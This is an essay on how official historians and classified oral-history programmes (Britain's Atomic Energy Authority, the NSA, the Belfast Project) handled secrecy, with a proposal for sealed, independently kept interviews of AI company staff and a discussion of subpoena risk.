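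Historians employed by an agency can still write critical histories. Wellerstein thinks J. Samuel Walker reached deeply critical conclusions while he was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian. Will Thomas, who writes histories under contract, adds that organisations often correct errors more thoroughly than academic colleagues would, because the history is about them.

Margaret Gowing joined Britain's Atomic Energy Authority as its historian and archivist in 1959, with no scientific training, no deadline and direct access to the chairman. MacLeod (2012) reports in *Margaret Mary Gowing* that she could read all the relevant government records, however secret, except for an undisclosed quantity of intelligence material. Officials had to clear her text, and she had no guarantee of publication.

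Gowing's *Britain and Atomic Energy, 1939–1945* came out in 1964. The censors asked for few changes but removed her footnotes, which readers could not consult until the Public Record Office made them available as typescript booklets in 1980. The book was still the first to print the 1940 memorandum in which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, showed that a uranium bomb was feasible.

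The next part of the history, which ran to 1952, was harder to write. The Authority, the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence all vetted it closely. Gowing and her assistant, Lorna Arnold, were official historians bound by the Official Secrets Act, yet the weapons establishment at Aldermaston would not let them take their own notes out of the building. To write about the first British bomb test, they had to make long journeys from home and work in the building while the records officer watched.

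Her reputation has held up well. The Independent wrote in its obituary that she had shown official history could meet "the most exacting academic standards". MacLeod also admires her, but he says her doubts about American cooperation, which dated from the end of the war, influenced critical parts of her books. That bias came from her own views, not from the vetting. Official historians still risk looking compromised, and Aldrich compares them to the local notables of the British Empire, who gained access and status but might seem like "colonial collaborators".

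Both historians also saved records, which may matter more than their books. When Gowing asked the physicist James Chadwick what he would do with the cabinets of papers in his attic, he groaned and said "burn them". She later helped to set up a centre that catalogued scientists' papers and found permanent homes for them.

The Authority set a useful precedent for AI companies. As a public corporation, it fell outside the Public Records Act of 1958, but it asked to be included. MacLeod thinks the earliest nuclear records would otherwise not have reached the public until the 1990s.

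### The NSA's secret interviews

The NSA has employed historians since 1954, though seldom as many as the historians themselves wanted. The first, Captain Thomas Dyer, asked for a staff of 35 and got two professional historians, a navy clerk and a typist. According to the NSA's *A Peek Behind The Scenes*, most of the histories written under his successor were never distributed, even inside the agency. In the late 1980s the historian Henry Schorreck wrote directly to the director, warning that the programme was heading for "extinction", and the director set up a dedicated history centre in 1989.

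The agency also records oral histories, and staff can discuss secret work because the interviews are classified. The interviewer announces the level of secrecy at the start of the tape. NSA's *Oral History 2003-12* (2003) was recorded as top secret. The interviewee, Juanita Moody, had an important role in the agency during the Cuban missile crisis. The agency's historians had already interviewed her in 1994 and for *Oral History 2001-28* (2001), so researchers can compare three accounts. Interviewers have also recorded people outside the leadership, including a courier, several directors' wives and people involved in a scheme for nursing mothers.

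Agencies release interviews slowly and unevenly. In June 1974 Wilson, Schorreck and Goodman began a long series of interviews with Frank Rowlett, one of the US Army's first modern codebreakers. The NSA declassified them in October 2021, 23 years after his death. A top-secret interview from 2000 with Barbara McNamara, a former NSA deputy director, was due for declassification in 2029, but the agency released it in 2016 after a freedom of information request. Interviewees can also have a say in what is released. According to a note on a 2011 interview with the head of the navy's cyber command, staff will prepare a redacted version, which needs his approval before its final release to the navy's historians.

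These interviews record secrets that staff could not have discussed with an outside historian. But the agency employs the interviewers, holds the tapes and decides what to release. For a time its history centre even came under the public affairs office.

### Who has interviewed AI developers?

Several projects have recorded the history of AI, mostly through its best-known researchers. The University of Edinburgh's *Oral Histories* page lists seven interviews from 2024, including one with Geoffrey Hinton, who studied there in the 1970s and became a leading figure in neural networks. Each interviewee received an information sheet and completed a consent form beforehand, then corrected the transcript before the university published it. The university put the audio online for six of the seven interviews, so listeners can compare it with the corrected transcript.

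The Computer History Museum in California has recorded more than a thousand interviews with people from the computing industry. It interviewed Edward Feigenbaum in 2007, some forty years after he had helped to invent expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning. Such interviews preserve recollections that would otherwise be lost, but they have all the problems of late testimony.

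Dwarkesh Patel's *The Scaling Era* (2025) avoids this delay. Patel, a podcaster, interviewed AI researchers and executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, while they were building the systems they discussed. *Between Hype and History* (2026), a review from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that oral historians have traditionally recorded people outside positions of power, such as steelworkers and coal miners, whereas Patel's book is "an oral history of the elite". The review argues that outsiders have described the AI industry's thinking poorly and that Patel gets closer to it.

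His interviews will be valuable because they show what the interviewees predicted before anyone knew the outcome. But the interviewees were speaking in public, and many were competing for investors and staff. They had little reason to describe a decision they regretted or a colleague they had overruled.

Other people's accounts are more scattered. Some engineers appear in Patel's book, and dissenters such as Brundage and Kokotajlo have spoken to reporters or published their own criticisms. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in 2024, people who label data and moderate content in countries including Kenya and Venezuela investigate their own workplaces. These workers are often employed by contractors, so they may never meet the developers of the model they help train. They can still explain how they interpreted the company's instructions and which answers they rewarded when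 the instructions made no sense. A historian who interviewed only executives would miss any difference between what the company intended to teach its model and what workers actually taught it.

### Terms for AI companies

AI companies could adopt the NSA's practice of recording people while their work is still secret, but with an outside organisation in charge. An agreement might say:

- The company's nondisclosure agreements let current staff, former staff and contractors' workers describe their work in a sealed interview. They may not hand over documents or give details that would help somebody steal a model or build a weapon.
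- A university or national library chooses the interviewers and keeps the recordings. The company gets no copy and does not learn who took part.
- The company cannot veto, delete or change anything. Before an interview opens, an independent reviewer decides whether any dangerous technical passage should stay closed for longer.
- Interviewers invite people from every part of a project within three months of a major decision, and again when they leave. They always invite anyone who objected.
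- An interview opens after ten years, or later if the interviewee prefers. Until then the company promises not to seek the recording in any lawsuit.

The US Navy already interviews people after operations and at the end of a posting. Prompt interviews are important because people forget so much in the first year and soon learn how a decision turned out. Suppose an engineer wanted to delay a model's release by a month. Interviewed soon afterwards, he could describe how worried he had been and whether anyone had pressed him to tone down his objection. If somebody later used the model to attack a hospital, the engineer might sincerely remember having been certain of disaster. The interviewer should ask him again after the attack and keep both versions.

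A company would probably worry about giving outsiders its secrets, but it could limit the risk by agreeing on a few interviewers who would ask mainly about decisions rather than training methods. Anthropic already exposes far more by giving six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. The terms are stricter than Gowing's because an interview is one person's testimony, and a company that edited it would change the evidence. If a company let a historian into its files, it could reasonably check the book for dangerous details. It should then deposit a complete version with footnotes, so that readers do not lose the references permanently.

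Some colleagues will want to answer accusations made in sealed interviews, which they cannot hear. Interviewers can partly address this by asking several people about the same dispute without telling them what the others said. A sealed interview could still be unfair to someone who refuses to take part.

### The Belfast tapes

A company's promise not to demand a recording does not bind a court. Boston College learned this through the Belfast Project, which began in 2001 and interviewed participants in the conflict in Northern Ireland, including former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The project promised to keep the interviews closed until the interviewees died. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the lawyer for the project's director, Ed Moloney, and one of its interviewers, Anthony McIntyre, later argued that such promises were "what made possible"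 the project.

In 2011 the US Justice Department subpoenaed the college on behalf of the British authorities, who were investigating the murder of Jean McConville, a Belfast mother of ten. The Provisional IRA had killed her in 1972 as a suspected informer. A treaty required the two countries to help each other with criminal investigations, so keeping the tapes in Massachusetts did not protect them. Letters Blogatory's *The First Circuit's Belfast Project Decision* (2012) describes how a federal appeals court rejected Moloney and McIntyre's challenge. The college itself fought part of the demand, and the same court cut the number of interviews it had to surrender from 85 to 11 on 31 May 2013 (the date given by its student newspaper, The Heights). The judges found the rest irrelevant to the McConville case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

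The interviewees had not received a clear warning. The form they signed restricted access until their deaths, but it left out the phrase that limited confidentiality "to the extent that American law allows". That phrase came from the college's agreement with Moloney. Courthouse News' *Britain Inches Closer Toward Confidential IRA Interviews* mistakenly says that each interviewee's contract included it.

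Prosecutors later charged Ivor Bell, a veteran republican, in connection with the murder, relying on tapes that they said recorded him. In 2019 a judge in Belfast excluded the tapes as unreliable, and the jury cleared him. The judge was concerned partly that people who expected nobody to hear them in their lifetimes had been free to lie or settle scores. People giving sealed interviews at an AI company would have the same freedom, but historians, unlike a criminal court, can use doubtful testimony if they check it against other records.

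Private lawsuits may threaten confidential interviews less than government subpoenas do. In 1998, in *Cusumano v. Microsoft*, the appeals court that later ruled on the Belfast tapes refused to make two business professors give Microsoft their interviews with employees of its rival Netscape. Microsoft wanted the interviews for its defence in an antitrust case, but it could question Netscape's employees itself. Folkman, in *Judge Young Rules Against BC In The Project Belfast Case*, calls this the best precedent for Boston College, but thinks courts have since become much less willing to protect such material from a government subpoena. A library might therefore be able to withhold an interview from the parties to a lawsuit like *Musk v. Altman* but still have to give it to prosecutors investigating a death.

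Splitting the encryption key, as proposed for the decision log, would not stop a court order. Legislators could extend the certificates of confidentiality that protect participants in some American health research from court demands. Legislators would probably make an exception for serious crimes, which would leave tapes like those from Belfast unprotected.

Without a new law, the library can promise to contest any subpoena, tell the interviewee about it where the law allows, and ask a judge to limit release to the relevant passages. The consent form should state plainly that a court may still order the recording's release. The Oral History Association tells interviewers not to make promises they cannot keep, and warns that subpoenas may override access restrictions. Anyone who may have broken the law should talk to a lawyer before giving an interview, and some will then decline.
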